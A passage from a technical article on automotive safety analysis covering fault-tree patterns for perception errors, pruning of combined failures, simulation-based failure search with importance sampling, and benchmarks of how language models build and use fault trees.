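The software should also let engineers decide how precise a pattern has to be. For the tracker that bridges nine frames, they could use "19 or more misses, including a run of at least ten", which is a useful option between the exact pattern and the simple count of 19 or more misses. The run is included because the tracker can lose the car for 19 frames only if the detector misses it at least ten times in a row at some point.

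This addition makes the pattern far less probable when misses are scattered, because runs of ten are then very rare. However, the new pattern depends on the tracker, so a change to the tracker could invalidate it. A program could begin with the simple pattern and refine it only if the detector fails to meet the limit, much as Storm adds states only while its bounds are too far apart.

#### Pruning combined failures

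The number of cases grows quickly when several inputs can be wrong at once, so the software has to leave some out. Leaving out combinations is easy to justify when the errors are independent and each is dangerous alone, because the combinations then add little to the total probability. If ten inputs each exceed their tolerance in one approach in 10,000, the probabilities of the single errors add up to 0.001. The probability of two or more errors together is at most 45 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than 0.05 per cent of that sum.

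The same rule would fail badly for redundant sensors, because they are dangerous only when they fail together. Ghadhab and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 calls for analysing more than two simultaneous faults if the safety concept relies on redundant safety mechanisms. A pruning program would therefore need information on which components back each other up.

#### Keeping up with software changes

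A MoSAFE tree can become wrong when a single number changes, whereas a tree from a block diagram needs an update when the blocks or their connections change. In the braking example, halving the intended gap behind a stopped car lowers the limit for the detector from 19 to 13 frames, even though the detector and the structure of the tree stay the same.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose tools that extract the model for one scenario from the complete design or from the code. SysML v2, a newer version of the design language, would make changes easier to follow. According to *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026), the language has a standard text notation, so programs can read a model and compare two versions of it. They could then flag every pattern that depends on a changed value.

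Fault trees can already be updated automatically when a system's hardware or software configuration changes. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), Pekaric, Groner and colleagues present a toolchain they built for a drone that can switch its software components on and off in flight. The toolchain generates a tree of faults and cyberattacks from the current components and data flow, converts it into a dynamic fault tree and passes it to Storm. The drone's planning software can use the resulting risk values, for instance when deciding whether to fly home. They report that the generation is fast enough for use during operation. For the attacks, they rely on a public score that estimates how likely someone is to exploit a known vulnerability, but no such public score exists for missed detections.

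### Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers can run the complete driving software in a simulator and use an optimisation program to search for collisions, which avoids the need to build a model. Czarnecki and Kuwajima distinguish three goals for this black-box search.

Falsification is a search for any collision. The program scores each run, for example by the smallest distance to the stopped car, and changes the weather, the positions or the timing to lower the score. A genetic algorithm, for instance, keeps the most dangerous scenarios and combines their features in new ones. In a search for the most likely failure, the program penalises scenarios with improbable conditions, so that it does not report a crash that depends on ten rare events at once.

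The third goal is to estimate the probability of a collision. Purely random runs are hopeless for rare failures, so engineers use importance sampling. They make errors more frequent in the simulator and give each collision a smaller weight:

estimated probability = average of (1 if the run ends in a collision, otherwise 0) × p(x)/q(x)

Here x is the sequence of errors in the run, p(x) is its probability in real driving, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

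If a vehicle collides whenever its detector misses 24 or more of 56 frames, and the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each frame, the probability of a collision is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Estimating it to within about 10% would take nearly 600 billion ordinary runs, or about a million years on one computer at the 54 seconds per run of the WISE-ADS test. If engineers raise the miss rate in the simulator to 43%, about half of the runs end in a collision. Each collision is then given a smaller weight to correct for the raised miss rate, so a run with exactly 24 misses counts as 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of a collision. With this method, about 600 runs are enough, and they take nine hours.

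The method works so well in this example because the engineers know that more misses are more dangerous. It cannot correct a false assumption that misses are independent, so if real misses cluster, even a precise estimate is useless. The same method can speed up calculations on fault trees. Budde, Ruijters and Stoelinga use it in DFTRES, a simulator for dynamic fault trees that can estimate failure probabilities below 10⁻³⁰.

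The two approaches have different strengths:

| | MoSAFE | Black-box search |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers examine | models of the vehicle and its components | the actual software in a simulator |
| Main cost | building and maintaining the models | a large number of runs |
| Meaning of a search that finds no danger | the models contain none | danger may remain |
| Result | an error limit for each component | examples of collisions, or an overall probability |

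The last row matters to suppliers because a company that builds only the detector can do little with a list of collisions involving another company's planner.

Some methods lie between the two. Engineers can inject errors inside the software, for instance to see how a wrong prediction affects the planner. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a method by Dreossi and colleagues that separates the neural networks from the conventional software. The method first runs the conventional software with perfect perception to find which situations that software meets. It then generates images of those situations that the networks misread, and searches for a sequence of such images that leads to a crash.

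Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend combining models with simulation, as they did in the WISE-ADS test, where they used the model to choose which 500 runs to make.

### Language models and fault trees

Generative AI can write a fault tree in seconds, but its mistakes may look convincing. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) asked Microsoft Copilot for a tree of a system that needs two of its three components. The system fails if any two components fail, so the tree needs the pairs A and B, A and C, and B and C. Copilot left out the last pair. If each component fails with a probability of 1%, Copilot's tree gives a system failure probability of 0.0199% instead of 0.0298%, underestimating the risk by about a third. *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase* (2024) tried generative AI on a more realistic example.

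*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models use a finished fault tree to find faults. It has 3,130 test cases, made from 126 trees that average 140 nodes and cover areas such as energy and aerospace. The researchers wrote three of the trees by hand. Two language models drafted the rest, and experts checked those drafts.

In each case, the language model receives the tree and questions a simulated user about the symptoms. The user gives vague answers and at some point corrects an earlier statement. The language model passes only if it finds every fault. A typical case takes about 40 turns. Wang and colleagues ran the main comparison on 372 cases:

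| Language model | All cases | 1–2 faults | 3–4 faults | 5 or more faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 70.5% | 50.0% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 65.6% | 50.0% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 56.6% | 50.8% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.4% | 55.7% | 37.9% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 34.4% | 28.2% | 24.6% |

The top three differ by only 13 cases, which could be chance. All five models date from 2025, so the scores are for an earlier generation.

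For every model except Qwen3-32B, the most common errors were in planning, such as asking again about something the user had already answered. Misreading the structure of the tree caused only 7% to 16% of the errors. Losing track of a long conversation was therefore a bigger problem than misreading the gates, and an engineer would avoid much of that problem by asking for the analysis of a tree in one step.

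The format of the tree also affected scores. Wang and colleagues wrote each tree as nested text, which took about 5,900 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A plain list of nodes and connections took 14,700 tokens and led to lower scores for DeepSeek-V3.2. In a small additional test, pictures of the trees yielded none of the correct paths, while the text version gave nearly perfect results. Companies that keep their fault trees as drawings would have to convert them to text first.

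Other research in 2026 uses language models for steps other than building the fault tree. *SAFARI* is an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis and risk assessment, which engineers do before building the tree. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* uses language models to correct faulty design models rather than write new ones, partly because engineers often do not write down their intentions.

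*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn driving code into a chain of events, which a conventional program then checks against fixed rules. The paper illustrates this with three faulty versions of an emergency braking function: one accelerates after detecting a pedestrian, one waits for a signal from a lidar the vehicle does not have, and one brakes before detecting anyone. The rules concern the order of events, such as "brake after the camera detects a pedestrian". A vehicle that brakes two seconds too late would still pass, so these rules cannot replace a pattern that specifies a duration.

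Leaving the final check to a conventional program makes sense for fault trees as well. Software that lists the minimal cut sets would have shown two pairs in Copilot's tree where an engineer expects three. But such software can't reveal a cause that both the language model and the engineer missed.
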